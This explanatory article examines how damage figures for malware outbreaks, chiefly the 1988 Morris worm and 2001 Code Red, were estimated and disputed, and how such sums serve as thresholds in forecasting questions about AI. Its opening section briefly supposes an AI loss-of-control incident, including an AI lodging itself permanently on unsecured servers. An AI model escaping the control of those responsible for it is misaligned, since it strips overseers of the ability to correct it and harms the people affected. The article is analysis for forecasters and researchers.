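# Disputed damage estimates for malware outbreaks and their use as thresholds in AI forecasting questions

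## How a damage figure comes to decide a forecasting question

In a forecasting question, people estimate the probability of an event, and written rules determine afterwards whether it happened. The outcome of several questions about artificial intelligence depends on a sum of money. One is *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. It resolves Yes if, during 2026, an AI system acts outside the control of those responsible for it and directly causes more than $100 million in damages. In one snapshot, the betting implied a 25% chance. The rules require damages to be "quantifiable and directly attributable" to the system. They accept incident databases, regulatory filings, court documents, financial disclosures and reporting by major news outlets as evidence, but give no method for adding up the damages.

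The closest past events with published damage figures are malware outbreaks. The comparison is fairly natural. A commenter on the Manifold question found it hard to imagine a $100 million incident in which the AI lacked the autonomy to lodge itself permanently on unsecured servers, which is roughly what malware does. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey about much larger harms, most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

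Four kinds of attack matter here. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. *Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms* (Paxson, 2005) contrasts it with a virus, which needs a user to do something before it can spread. A botnet is a set of hijacked devices controlled by one operator, and the Congressional Research Service's *Botnets, Cybercrime, and Cyberterrorism* describes how criminals rent these networks out. A denial-of-service attack makes a website or online service unreachable, often by having a botnet send it traffic all at once. A wiper destroys the data on the machines it reaches, so their owners have to rebuild them. Most of the cost of a wiper comes from repairs, while most of the cost of a denial-of-service attack comes from a few hours of interrupted business.

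### Criteria and resolvers

A question's resolution criteria are its written rules. The damage threshold is the sum that an event must exceed for the question to resolve Yes, and the resolver is the person or body that applies the criteria and declares the answer. On Manifold, the resolver is usually whoever wrote the question. On Metaculus, a forecasting platform that scores people's probabilities and involves no betting, the platform's own administrators resolve questions, except for a few unusually important ones, for which it appoints a named individual or group called a Resolution Council.

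Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret the same text differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own. The platform therefore allows two outcomes besides Yes and No. An administrator resolves a question as Ambiguous when it is unclear what happened, for instance because media reports conflict. Annulment is for cases where what happened is clear but the question's text didn't cover it. Forecasters receive no score in either case.

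A damage question can fail because the facts are unclear, as when one consultancy puts an outbreak at $60 million, another puts it at $300 million, and nobody can tell which is nearer. It can also fail because its criteria are incomplete, as when every cost is on record but the criteria don't specify whether a delayed order counts as damage. Metaculus also separates questions about what a particular organisation publishes from questions about the truth, which use a publication only as a proxy. Writers of damage questions nearly always want to know the true damage, but the resolver will nearly always have to rely on a published figure.

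### Why writers choose money

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the Clairvoyance Test, which they credit to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. The guidelines give whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply as an example of a question that has difficulty passing. "Loss of control" is similarly hard to judge. A sum of money seems easier to judge, and it seems to fit the rest of the advice, which favours numerical data from reliable public sources, exact units, and answers that an administrator can settle in about 15 minutes. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* sets its threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in 2021 prices.

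Money also puts events as different as an aircraft crash, a building collapse and a database theft on one scale. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* goes furthest, counting each death as $10 million of damage. A large sum also marks an event as serious, which is why lawmakers and campaigners use it too. For example, the Future of Life Institute's (2026) model bill on liability for AI developers includes $1 billion or more in property damage among its definitions of catastrophic harm.

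Damage thresholds are less closely linked to severity than they appear, because sources pair dollars with deaths at very different rates. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* equates a thousand deaths with a billion dollars, or $1 million per death, a tenth of the other question's rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey asked about an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damages by 2050 (the median expert gave it a 62% chance). MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* pairs the same $100 billion with a million deaths.

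The objectivity of a damage figure is also doubtful, because even a clairvoyant who saw every expense and lost hour of work after an outbreak would have to ask which ones to count. There is no official series of damage figures either. *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (Cashell, Jackson and colleagues, 2004), a report for the US Congress, found no standard method for measuring the costs. Consulting firms' worldwide totals for 2003 ranged from $13 billion for worms and viruses only to $226 billion for all overt attacks, and the report called the underlying method "basically anecdotal".

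### What "damage" can include

Direct loss is the cost to the organisations hit, mainly repair work and interrupted business. Downstream loss is the cost to their customers and suppliers. Published totals draw on both and on several other items, some of which only transfer money between parties or delay a purchase. The table separates losses to victims from losses to the economy as a whole.

| Item | Effect on the economy as a whole |
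|---|---|
| Repair labour | A real loss, if the technicians would otherwise have done other useful work |
| Idle staff | A real loss, less whatever the staff make up later |
| Lost sales | A real loss if the customer goes without; largely a transfer if the customer buys from a rival |
| Delayed sales | A postponement; only the wait has a cost |
| Downstream loss | A real loss, with the same deductions for sales that move or wait |
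| Insured loss | No extra loss: the insurer bears part of a cost that appears elsewhere in the table |
| Ransom or theft | A transfer from the victim to the criminal |
| Fall in share price | A change in what investors think the company is worth, partly reflecting the same lost profits |
| Later security spending | A real use of resources, but one that buys future protection and might have come anyway |

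Overlaps between categories of damage are easy to miss. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, one speaker put the damage from the Blaster worm at $525 million or more, in the form of "lost productivity, wasted hours, lost sales, extra bandwidth". Lost productivity and wasted hours may well be the same hours, and lost sales can include the cost of those hours too. For example, if a factory loses $100 of sales but saves $30 on materials by not producing, it is $70 worse off. If it also paid $40 in wages to idle workers, the $70 already includes them. Adding the wages to the full value of the sales gives $140, twice the true loss.

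People also disagree about whether ransom and stolen money count as damage. To an economist who adds up everyone's gains and losses, including the thief's, stolen money cancels out. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) instead counts money taken from victims' accounts as a direct loss, then adds defence costs and indirect losses, which fall on society at large and can't be assigned to a particular victim. The paper treats cleaning up computers in a spam botnet as an indirect loss, so its categories don't exactly match direct and downstream loss as defined above. The total can depend heavily on which categories are counted. For example, the botnet behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion.

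Losses in share value can exceed all the other costs in a damage estimate. Cashell and colleagues reviewed studies in which companies lost between 1% and 5% of their market value in the days after an attack. The average company on the New York Stock Exchange was worth about $4.4 billion at the end of 2003, so a 2.3% fall at one such company would pass a $100 million threshold without any repair costs. Cashell and colleagues describe these as paper losses spread over thousands of investors, and the studies did not establish whether the falls lasted. One study also found that the shares of computer security firms rose by 1.4% after attacks were announced, and damage totals do not subtract this gain.

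The same problem has already arisen with AI. The background notes to the $100 million Manifold question mention a chatbot error that erased $100 billion of shareholder value, a thousand times the threshold. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares questions of this type. A reader asked in the comments whether a fall of about $1 trillion in technology shares after the Chinese model DeepSeek became popular would count as damage. The reply was that most of the questions explicitly excluded it and two did not.

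### Two ways to reach a total

A multiplied estimate starts from a count of machines:

loss = machines affected × cost per machine

Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson used this approach in 2004 for a hypothetical worst-case worm aimed at Microsoft Windows. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (2004), they assumed 50 million infected computers and counted lost productivity, repair time, lost data and damage to the machines. They left out any effect on critical infrastructure and secondary losses, which they called "hard-to-estimate (and often grossly inflated)". Their estimates ranged from $52 billion to $103 billion, or $1,040 to $2,060 per infected computer.

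The count of 50 million computers was an extrapolation from Blaster. Eight million infected systems had contacted Microsoft for the tool that removed Blaster, which appeared almost a month after the company patched the flaw. A worm that came before any patch could presumably reach far more. This is a reasonable argument for a count well above eight million, but not for 50 million in particular. The damage total is proportional to the count, so at the lower cost per computer, eight million machines would give about $8.3 billion.

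Stuart Staniford, who had been a third author, withdrew his name because he thought the estimate was too low. Donelan (2004), in *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, suspected that it was too high. Donelan pointed out that some owners rebuild their Windows computers a few times a year anyway, and if companies already budget for this, a worm adds less to their costs than the full repair bill. The same problem affects any estimate that multiplies a cost per machine, because that figure should include only the cost the worm adds, and people usually observe the whole cost.

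A bottom-up estimate adds up the losses that named victims have reported. A resolver can check the source of each loss. But a victim that reports nothing counts as zero, and Cashell and colleagues found that organisations have strong incentives to conceal attacks.

The effect of leaving a silent victim out of a damage estimate depends on which victim it is, because cyber losses are very uneven. CISA's *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020), a review by the US government's cybersecurity agency, cites a set of 921 incidents with a median cost of $250,000, a mean of $7.84 million and a maximum of $750 million. Multiplying the mean by 921 gives the set's true total, about $7.2 billion, and the largest incident alone accounts for a tenth of it. A bottom-up estimate can therefore be nearly complete with only a handful of victims if they are the ones with the largest losses. Multiplying the median by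 921 gives only $230 million, about a thirtieth of the true total, so an estimate that multiplies a typical cost by the number of victims can be badly wrong even when the count is exact.

Suppose a worm infects 200,000 office computers. An analyst assumes that each infection takes four hours of a technician's time and leaves the computer's user idle for ten hours, and values all of that time at $50 an hour. The estimated cost is $700 per computer, or $140 million in total. If the users did other useful work for half of those ten hours, the cost falls to $450 per computer, or $90 million in total.

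Suppose that five organisations, which own 60,000 of the computers, publish their losses. A manufacturer reports $30 million, a hospital group $12 million, and three smaller firms $10 million between them. The bottom-up estimate is therefore $52 million, which excludes any losses from the other 140,000 computers. The manufacturer later says that $20 million of its figure was for orders it shipped the following month. Removing those orders lowers the estimate to $32 million.

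A resolver applying a $100 million threshold might then have both a newspaper report of the analyst's $140 million estimate and the five companies' disclosures. The Manifold rules accept both kinds of source. On Metaculus, an administrator who found no good reason to prefer one would probably have to declare the question Ambiguous.

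## The Morris worm, 1988: from $100,000 to $97 million

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the Internet on 2 November 1988. The Internet then linked about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, government laboratories and research companies. Within three weeks, published damage estimates ranged from $2 million to $97 million, and a later range started at $100,000. Many accounts from the time call the worm a virus.

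According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling in his criminal appeal, Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without anyone noticing. It entered computers by exploiting flaws in two common programs, guessing passwords, and using settings that let people move between computers without a password. Before copying itself onto a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already running there. Morris worried that system managers would fake a "yes" to keep it out, so he made it copy itself anyway after every seventh "yes". He underestimated how often the worm would return to the same computer, and copies piled up until many machines slowed to a halt or crashed.

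The worm did not damage any files, and *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), the MIT group's analysis of the program, found that it never tried to destroy data. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) noted that the worm's author could easily have added destructive commands. The harm was therefore almost all lost computing and staff time, as described in *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress. Staff at Berkeley and MIT worked through two nights to understand the program and write repairs. Most sites had removed it by the evening of Friday 4 November, although some stayed off the network for almost a month.

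Many of the computers that lost service were never infected. Sites disconnected themselves as a precaution, and the Defense Communications Agency cut the links between the military network Milnet and the research network Arpanet for almost 24 hours. At SRI International, a research institute, staff shut down more than 120 machines in one centre and, Spafford recorded, found the worm on a third to a half of them. Anyone estimating the damage had to decide whether to count the uninfected machines.

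### Where the count of 6,000 came from

Press accounts put the number of infected computers at about 6,000. GAO reported that this figure came from an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at MIT. Someone had then applied that rate to all 60,000 computers on the network.

GAO objected that other sites did not have the same proportion of vulnerable machines. The worm could infect only VAX and Sun-3 computers, and only if they ran certain versions of Unix. Machines at the University of Pennsylvania recorded 210 attempted break-ins over 12 hours, but none of the machines was vulnerable. At SRI, the worm infected a large share of one centre's machines.

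MIT was also an unusual place to sample. Eichin and Rochlis report that Project Athena, a large computing project there, had already switched off the mail feature that the worm exploited. None of Athena's production servers caught the worm, though several private workstations and development machines did. Such precautions might have made MIT's infection rate lower than the network's. But a campus with many VAX and Sun machines could easily have had a higher rate than average, so it isn't clear whether the extrapolation was too high or too low.

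A Harvard researcher who had questioned users over the Internet told GAO that 1,000 to 3,000 infected computers was a more accurate estimate. Spafford also estimated that the worm affected fewer than 3,000 machines, or less than 5%. There is some evidence for a higher count, however. Eichin and Rochlis relay a message from Paul Flaherty at Stanford, who reported that the worm had reached most of the university's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. If he was right, Stanford alone had more than 1,250 infections, which exceeds the Harvard researcher's low estimate for the entire network. Flaherty wrote only two days after the release and may have been guessing.

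No organisation was responsible for counting infections, so the number was never settled. People still cite the 10% figure as fact, for example in Tom's Hardware's *37 years ago this week, the Morris worm infected 10% of the Internet* (2025).

The highest count of infected computers is at most six times the lowest, but the highest damage estimate is 970 times the lowest. Most of the disagreement about damage must therefore come from the cost people assigned to each infection, or from costs at computers the worm never infected.

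### Stoll's $2 million and McAfee's $97 million

One early estimate came from Clifford Stoll, an astrophysicist and computer security expert who was then a visiting professor at Harvard. In Galperin's article *Computer 'Virus' Infects Nation With Built-In Wile*, published in the *Harvard Crimson* on 12 November 1988, Stoll put the damage at $2 million, covering both computer downtime and the labour of removing the worm. Stoll knew the outbreak first-hand, having alerted the network operations centres while it was spreading, but the article gives no breakdown of his estimate.

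Five days later, John McAfee announced a figure almost 50 times as large. McAfee directed the Computer Virus Industry Association, a group of 11 antivirus companies. In the Associated Press article *Damage From Computer Virus Set at $97 Million*, he called the calculations "very conservative" and suggested that the real cost was "probably well over $100 million". Antivirus companies benefit when people believe that viruses are expensive, which is a reason to check McAfee's arithmetic but doesn't show that his total was wrong.

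Two components have published dollar values, $29.4 million for lost productivity and $41.5 million for computer downtime. Together they account for $70.9 million of the $97 million, leaving about $26 million for everything else. Most of the rest was presumably the labour of shutting systems down, searching for the worm and removing it, since McAfee described this work as the second main category of damage.

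McAfee also gave totals of 2.076 million machine hours of downtime and 1.132 million hours of unnecessary work by people. Dividing the $41.5 million by the machine hours gives $20 per hour of downtime. If the unnecessary work was the clean-up, the remaining $26 million works out to about $23 an hour, a believable rate for skilled staff in 1988. Both rates are modest, so the total is large mainly because of the number of hours.

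Most of those hours can't have come from infected machines. McAfee estimated that the worm infected 7.3% of 85,000 affected systems, or about 6,200, which is close to the press figure. If all of them were down for two full days, they lost about 298,000 machine hours, a seventh of McAfee's total. The rest must have come from uninfected computers whose networks had closed or slowed down. The average downtime across all 85,000 systems was about 24 hours.

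It was reasonable for McAfee to include uninfected machines, because the worm did cause sites to disconnect them. But there are several problems with how the estimate treats them:

- Other sources put the whole Internet at about 60,000 computers. At the same average downtime per machine, using 60,000 instead of 85,000 would reduce the downtime cost from $41.5 million to about $29 million.
- McAfee's durations seem to conflict. He had 90% of the networks closing for an average of 16 hours, and half of the networks down for 36 hours or more. If half were down for at least 36 hours, the average among the 90% that closed would be at least 20 hours. The two statements fit together only if "closed" and "down" meant different things.
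- A computer without a network connection can still do useful work. The MIT Media Lab disconnected itself because the worm was using up computing power that people needed, and Eichin and Rochlis describe the loss of network service there as a minor problem. Valuing each hour offline as an hour with no computer at all would overstate the loss.
- Some of the work was only delayed. McAfee compared the outbreak to a bomb threat that leaves a factory idle while it still pays wages and overheads. A researcher could often run a postponed calculation the following night, at little extra cost.

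These problems mostly affect the estimates of downtime and lost productivity. The estimate of 1.132 million hours of clean-up labour is harder to dismiss on general grounds, but it is large for an Internet of just over 500 networks. The average network would have needed more than 2,200 hours, or over a year of one person's full-time work.

### The range in the GAO report

GAO's report followed in June 1989 and gave no official estimate of the damage. The auditors explained that nobody knew how many machines the worm had infected, and that the staff time spent on it probably differed from site to site. They quoted the Harvard researcher who had estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infections and losses of between $100,000 and $10 million.

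GAO did not name this researcher. It may well have been Stoll, who was at Harvard and whose $2 million estimate falls within the range. If so, the three published estimates came from only two people, and Stoll's earlier figure doesn't independently support the range.

The table shows each total divided by the press count of infected machines and by the Harvard researcher's count. The researcher's range appears as two rows.

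| Estimate | Total | Cost per machine if 6,000 were infected | Cost per machine if 1,000 to 3,000 were infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard researcher, low | $100,000 | $17 | $33 to $100 |
| Stoll | $2 million | $333 | $667 to $2,000 |
| Harvard researcher, high | $10 million | $1,667 | $3,333 to $10,000 |
| McAfee | $97 million | $16,167 | $32,333 to $97,000 |

At McAfee's implied labour rate of $23 an hour, $17 would pay for about 45 minutes of a technician's time. That might cover restarting one computer, but not working out what had gone wrong. McAfee's $16,167 would pay for about 700 hours, or four months of full-time work on each infected machine. Dividing the $97 million total by all 85,000 systems in the estimate gives a less strange figure of about $1,140 each, but that is still a lot for machines that were mostly free of the worm.

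### What individual sites lost

Only a few sites published their own losses. NASA's Ames Research Center estimated $72,500 and the Department of Energy's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory $100,000. GAO attributed both figures mainly to lost staff time. Together they come to $172,500, which is more than the $100,000 low end of the range GAO quoted on the same page. A national total of $100,000 is therefore not credible unless both laboratories greatly overstated their losses.

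According to the Second Circuit, the worm's estimated cost at individual installations, including leading universities, military sites and medical research centres, ranged from $200 to more than $53,000. The estimates for Ames and Livermore are both well above $53,000, so the court probably left them out or counted fewer of their costs. The court did not need a total for all the installations and did not calculate one.

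The US government's review suggests that costs were so uneven because sites spent very different amounts of time responding. Researchers and officials met on 8 November 1988, and the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) recorded estimates from two sites. SRI's Computer Science Laboratory estimated that it took three hours of work to shut down its connection, repair its mail programs and return to service. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory estimated 500 hours, even though the worm had attacked only one or two of its computers. At $23 an hour, the work cost about $70 at SRI's laboratory and about $11,500 at the Army's.

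The Army laboratory did much more than repair those one or two machines. Its staff connected a protected computer to the network to capture a copy of the worm, analysed parts of the program, and wrote software to check their other machines for infection. They planned to stay off the network until they were confident every computer was clean. Some of this work was a response to the worm, and some improved security for the future. Multiplying the number of infected machines by a typical repair cost would have left out nearly all of this work.

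Damage estimates can also depend heavily on which part of an organisation reports. At SRI, the Computer Science Laboratory lost three hours of work, while another centre shut down over 120 machines. A survey of the laboratory alone would have recorded almost no harm to SRI.

Staff at virtually every site also spent an "inordinate" amount of time with journalists, according to the people at the meeting. The worm caused those hours too, in the sense that the journalists would not have called without it. None of the published estimates specifies whether it includes them.

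The site figures make $97 million hard to believe. Reaching it would take 970 losses the size of Livermore's. If each of the 500 or so networks had lost $100,000, the total would be about $50 million, and most of them probably lost less than a major national laboratory did. The total could have been higher, because one network could connect several large sites. But to reach $97 million, many networks would have had to lose far more than any published site figure.

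Stoll's estimate of $2 million looks more plausible, though it may be low. Ames and Livermore alone would account for almost 9% of it, and the worm reached most of the country's major research centres. Fifty sites with losses like those at Ames would bring the total to $3.6 million. A total of several million dollars, mostly for staff time, seems to fit the few reported losses best. Including the value of lost computer time could raise that total considerably, but there is no record of how much work the idle computers would otherwise have done.

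### How GAO came to be credited with $100 million

The people at the post-mortem meeting also warned of "circular reporting of incorrect and misleading data", because journalists were interviewing many sites separately. They recommended that the government appoint a single national contact for the press.

*The NSA versus Morris* (Botezatu 2008), a history on the website of the antivirus company Bitdefender, attributes to GAO an estimate of between $10 million and $100 million. The article's full title also puts the damage at $100 million. GAO made no estimate, and the range it quoted from the Harvard researcher was $100,000 to $10 million. The misquotation multiplies the bottom of the range by 100 and the top by 10, and it presents one person's rough guess as the finding of a government audit.

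It isn't clear how the mistake arose. Someone may have combined the $10 million in GAO's report with McAfee's total of nearly $100 million, or simply misplaced some zeros. The misquoted range would mislead a resolver who relied on it. If a question asked whether the worm caused more than $10 million in damage, every value in the range that GAO quoted would resolve it No, but every value in the misquoted range except the lowest would resolve it Yes. A resolver could find the error by reading a single page of GAO's report, but only if they thought to check the later account.

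### The $1,000 threshold in the prosecution

The criminal case against Morris also involved a damage threshold. The *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* made it a crime to intentionally access certain computers without authorisation, and thereby alter, damage or destroy information or prevent authorised use, if this caused losses to one or more victims with "a value aggregating $1,000 or more during any one year period". The Act required no minimum loss if the intrusion affected, or could affect, someone's medical care.

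The Act defined terms such as "Federal interest computer" and "financial institution" but not "loss", which Congress defined only in later amendments. In principle, the lawyers could have argued about idle computers, delayed work and precautionary shutdowns, as the people estimating the national total might have.

Those arguments could not have changed whether the loss reached $1,000. The smallest published total for the worm is 100 times that amount, and McAfee's is 97,000 times. The Act allowed prosecutors to add up losses across victims, so five installations at $200 each, the court's lowest figure, would have been enough. About 44 hours of staff time at $23 an hour would also have been enough, and the Army laboratory alone had spent 500 hours.

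The difficult legal questions concerned the meaning of the Act's terms and Morris's intent. Before anyone had been charged, GAO pointed out that the Act did not define "access" or "prevents the authorized use". It was unclear whether a program that only slowed a computer prevented its use, or whether entering through electronic mail, which was open to outsiders, counted as unauthorised access. After a jury convicted him, Morris argued on appeal that prosecutors had to prove he intended to cause the loss, and that he had not acted without authorisation. The Second Circuit rejected both arguments.

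The maximum sentence under the Act also didn't depend on how far the loss exceeded $1,000. It was five years in prison for a first offence. Morris received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

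## Code Red, 2001: one firm's $2.6 billion

Nearly all published damage estimates for Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in the summer of 2001, fall between $2 billion and $2.75 billion, whereas those for the Morris worm differ by a factor of almost a thousand. Most of the Code Red figures with a known origin come from one research firm, Computer Economics of Carlsbad, California, so the narrower range may not reflect better measurement.

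Code Red infected machines through a flaw in Internet Information Server (IIS), Microsoft's software for running websites. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, a 2002 paper from the internet measurement group CAIDA, describe a first version that spread slowly from 12 July because every copy tried the same list of addresses. A second version, in which each copy generated its own random list, appeared on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours.

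The worm wrote "Hacked by Chinese" on some of the websites it reached, and from the 20th to the 28th of each month infected machines tried to flood the White House website with traffic. Restarting a machine removed the worm, but the machine could be reinfected until it had the patch Microsoft had released in June. On 4 August an unrelated worm, Code Red II, began to exploit the same flaw. It left a back door that let other attackers take over the machine, so *Information Security* (Rhodes, 2001), GAO's testimony to Congress on the outbreak, recommended erasing the disk and reinstalling everything. Damage estimates for Code Red normally cover both worms.

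### Four totals in one month

Press reports put the damage at $1.2 billion on 1 August, just as the worm started spreading again after a pause. The BBC article *Code Red cost tops $1.2bn* (Schepp, 2001) did not name the source of this estimate, but the only cost expert in the article was Michael Erbschloe, vice president of research at Computer Economics. The US government's National Infrastructure Protection Center declined to give a figure. Its spokeswoman said it would start with the number of infected systems and "would not get into dollar loss for quite some time yet".

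MacTech's *Code Red damages top US$1 billion* reported the $1.2 billion estimate and a count of more than 360,000 infected servers. A week later, *Security Firm Blamed For Code Red Costs* (McWilliams, 2001) reported that Computer Economics put the total at more than $2 billion for 760,000 computers. By 29 August, Rhodes was quoting the firm's figures of 975,000 servers and over $2.4 billion. Two days later, the firm announced $2.6 billion, an estimate based on about one million infected servers, according to StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2001).

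| Date in 2001 | Infected machines | Total | Total per infected machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 360,000 | $1.2 billion | $3,330 |
| 8 August | 760,000 | $2.05 billion | $2,700 |
| 29 August | 975,000 | $2.4 billion | $2,460 |
| 31 August | 1,000,000 | $2.6 billion | $2,600 |

From 8 August to the end of the month, the number of machines rose by 32% and the estimated total cost by 27%, as one would expect if the total was calculated by multiplying the number of machines by a cost per machine.

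The components of the total changed much more than the cost per machine did. Computerworld's *Study* split the 8 August figure into $1.29 billion for repair labour and $716 million for lost productivity. In the final version, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, $1.1 billion was for cleaning infected systems and checking whether more than 8 million servers needed the patch. The other $1.5 billion was for the lost productivity of users, helpdesk staff and IT staff, and the effect on customers.

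The estimate of repair costs fell by $190 million in about three weeks, even though the count rose by 240,000 machines. The total spent on repairs can't fall over time, so Computer Economics must have changed its assumptions or moved some of the labour from one heading to the other. The second seems more likely, because the overall cost per machine barely changed.

If so, the line between repair and lost productivity wasn't very clear. Slashdot's *Virus Cost Estimate For 2001 Tops $10 Billion* (2001), a discussion among readers of a technology site, quotes a definition from the press coverage that counts time support staff spend on viruses instead of their regular responsibilities as lost productivity. The hours an IT department spends cleaning a server could go under either heading, and the published breakdowns don't show whether the firm counted them twice.

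### Erbschloe's method

Leyden (2002), in *Lies, damned lies and anti-virus statistics*, reported Erbschloe's description of the method. Computer Economics consulted antivirus companies, governments, law enforcement and major firms, then estimated how many people had received a virus and, from that, how many had been infected. It then used benchmarks for the cost of cleaning a computer to estimate the cost of patching systems and the working time lost.

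The second step works for a virus that arrives by email, but Code Red had no email recipients to count. Erbschloe told Computerworld that for the August total, the firm studied news reports and expert analyses to find a "consensus" number of infected machines. It combined that number with its existing data on the average clean-up cost per server, which ranged from $300 to more than $1,000.

These benchmarks are plausible for a professionally run server. Erbschloe told the BBC that companies sometimes paid outside consultants $300 an hour. At that rate, an hour of restarting and patching a server would cost $300, and four hours of rebuilding one after Code Red II would cost $1,200.

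The published total is harder to derive from the benchmarks. Cleaning 760,000 machines at $1,000 each would cost $760 million, but the firm's repair figure was $1.29 billion, or about $1,700 per machine. The average could be that high only if many servers cost far more than $1,000 to clean, or if the figure also covered work on machines that the worm never infected.

A consensus of news reports is also a weak basis for the count, because reporters copy numbers from each other and from research firms. When Rhodes needed a total for infected servers, he cited Computer Economics, which had assembled its number from published reports.

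As Cashell and colleagues explain, Computer Economics sold its data to subscribers and kept its model private, so other researchers could not check the assumptions behind the rest of the calculation. The firm also sold security services, which gave it some incentive to report high figures, much as McAfee's association had in 1988.

### The objections from Sophos and MessageLabs

In January 2002, Computer Economics published its damage totals for 2001, including $2.62 billion for Code Red. Two British security companies criticised the figures in Leyden's article. Graham Cluley of Sophos called them a "guesstimate" and said most companies don't know what a virus has cost them. Alex Shipp of MessageLabs asked how a third party could produce a figure if the victims couldn't. Both companies said Computer Economics had never contacted them for infection statistics.

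Some evidence suggests that victims did not know their own losses from Code Red. A spokesman for Road Runner, a cable internet service, told Computerworld that the worm had affected fewer than 1,000 of the service's 1.2 million residential customers. Moore and colleagues counted 5,862 infected addresses under Road Runner's domain name on 19 July alone. Some may have belonged to businesses, but the company had probably missed most of the infections on its network.

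Ignorance of this kind can make an estimate too low as well as too high. Cluley pointed out that viruses can also damage a company's reputation and its relations with customers, which is hard to put a price on. A firm that overlooks this damage will underreport its losses.

The complaint about never being contacted is weaker for Code Red than for other outbreaks, because MessageLabs filtered email and Code Red didn't spread by email. Antivirus companies had limited data too. John Donovan, who ran Symantec's Australian business, explained in Computerworld's *Battling the Code Red worm* that most antivirus products missed the original worm because it stayed in memory and never wrote itself to the disk. Sophos and MessageLabs therefore probably couldn't have improved the count much. But if antivirus companies had so little data, the first step of Erbschloe's method, consulting them, can't have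 helped much either.

Leyden's article also raised the objection that patching is a core part of most system administrators' work. This applies particularly to the inspection of 8 million servers. Administrators should have checked whether their servers needed the June patch even without a worm, so Code Red mostly made them do so sooner and more hurriedly.

Salaried time can, however, cost a company money. One Slashdot reader at a small research company said he couldn't bill a client for the hours he spent cleaning up after SirCam, an email virus from the same summer. He estimated that every dollar of his pay for that work cost the company three. This is a good reason to count some staff time, though most IT departments don't bill clients by the hour.

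Erbschloe rejected the criticism angrily. He said antivirus companies quoted his firm's figures when the numbers suited them and disagreed when they didn't. He called the $13.2 billion total for all of 2001 "accurate" but "not an audit", and declined to say how accurate it was. He argued that the figures helped customers decide how much to spend on antivirus software.

The firm's later revisions suggest that the margin of error was wide. Computer Economics' *Malicious Code Attacks Had $13.2 Billion Economic Impact in 2001* (2002) put the cost of Nimda, another 2001 worm, at $635 million. By September 2003 the firm had raised its estimates to $1.5 billion for Nimda and $2.75 billion for Code Red, according to a table in the report by Cashell and colleagues. The original Nimda estimate was probably not very accurate, since it more than doubled, although the worm may have caused some further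 damage after January 2002.

### Checking the total against CAIDA's count

CAIDA counted infected machines directly by monitoring a large block of unused internet addresses. Nobody had a good reason to contact those addresses, so a machine that repeatedly tried to reach web servers there was almost certainly infected. CAIDA counted 359,000 such machines on 19 July.

As a rough check, 359,000 machines at $2,600 each would have cost about $0.93 billion, roughly a third of the published $2.6 billion.

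CAIDA's count of 359,000 infected machines covers a single version of the worm on a single day. Code Red spread again in August, and Code Red II aimed seven out of eight of its attempts at nearby addresses, so it could spread inside a company's network without CAIDA seeing it. The number of machines infected over the whole summer was almost certainly higher.

The other reason is that the cost of inspecting 8 million servers doesn't depend on how many of them were infected. Computer Economics did not publish the inspection cost separately. If each inspection cost $50, inspections would account for $400 million of the $1.1 billion, leaving $700 per infected machine for cleaning. Adding $1,500 per machine for lost productivity makes $2,200, or $790 million for 359,000 machines. With the inspections, the total would be $1.19 billion. If the whole $1.1 billion went on inspections, the total would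 be about $1.64 billion.

Moore and colleagues show why it is difficult to replace the 359,000 with a count for the whole of August. Between 2 and 16 August they saw two million addresses spreading the worm, but no more than 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period. Many internet providers gave a customer's computer a new address each time it connected, so one infected machine could be counted many times. A whole office of infected machines could also share one address and be counted as a single machine. At $2,600 each, 143,000 machines would cost $0.37 billion and two million would cost $5.2 billion. Computer Economics' figure of one million lies between the two, and there is no good way to tell how close it was to the true number.

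The $2,600 is also doubtful, because most infected machines don't seem to have been busy web servers. In early August, Moore and colleagues could identify the type of about a fifth of the infected addresses. About 95% of these were home dial-up or broadband connections, and only about 2% were web servers. The number of active infections also rose at around 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening, which suggests that the infected machines included office computers whose users didn't know they were running web server software.

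At $50 an hour, $1,500 of lost productivity is 30 hours of work for every infected machine. A server that 60 people rely on could cause that loss by failing for half an hour, but a home computer, or an office computer whose user noticed nothing, is very unlikely to have caused it. Donovan reported that infected servers did not crash, so even they often kept working.

Many owners hadn't paid for a repair either. On 14 August, Moore and colleagues found that 40% of the machines infected in the United States on 19 July were still unpatched, as were 87% of those in China. Some of these owners may have removed the original worm by restarting their machines, which costs almost nothing.

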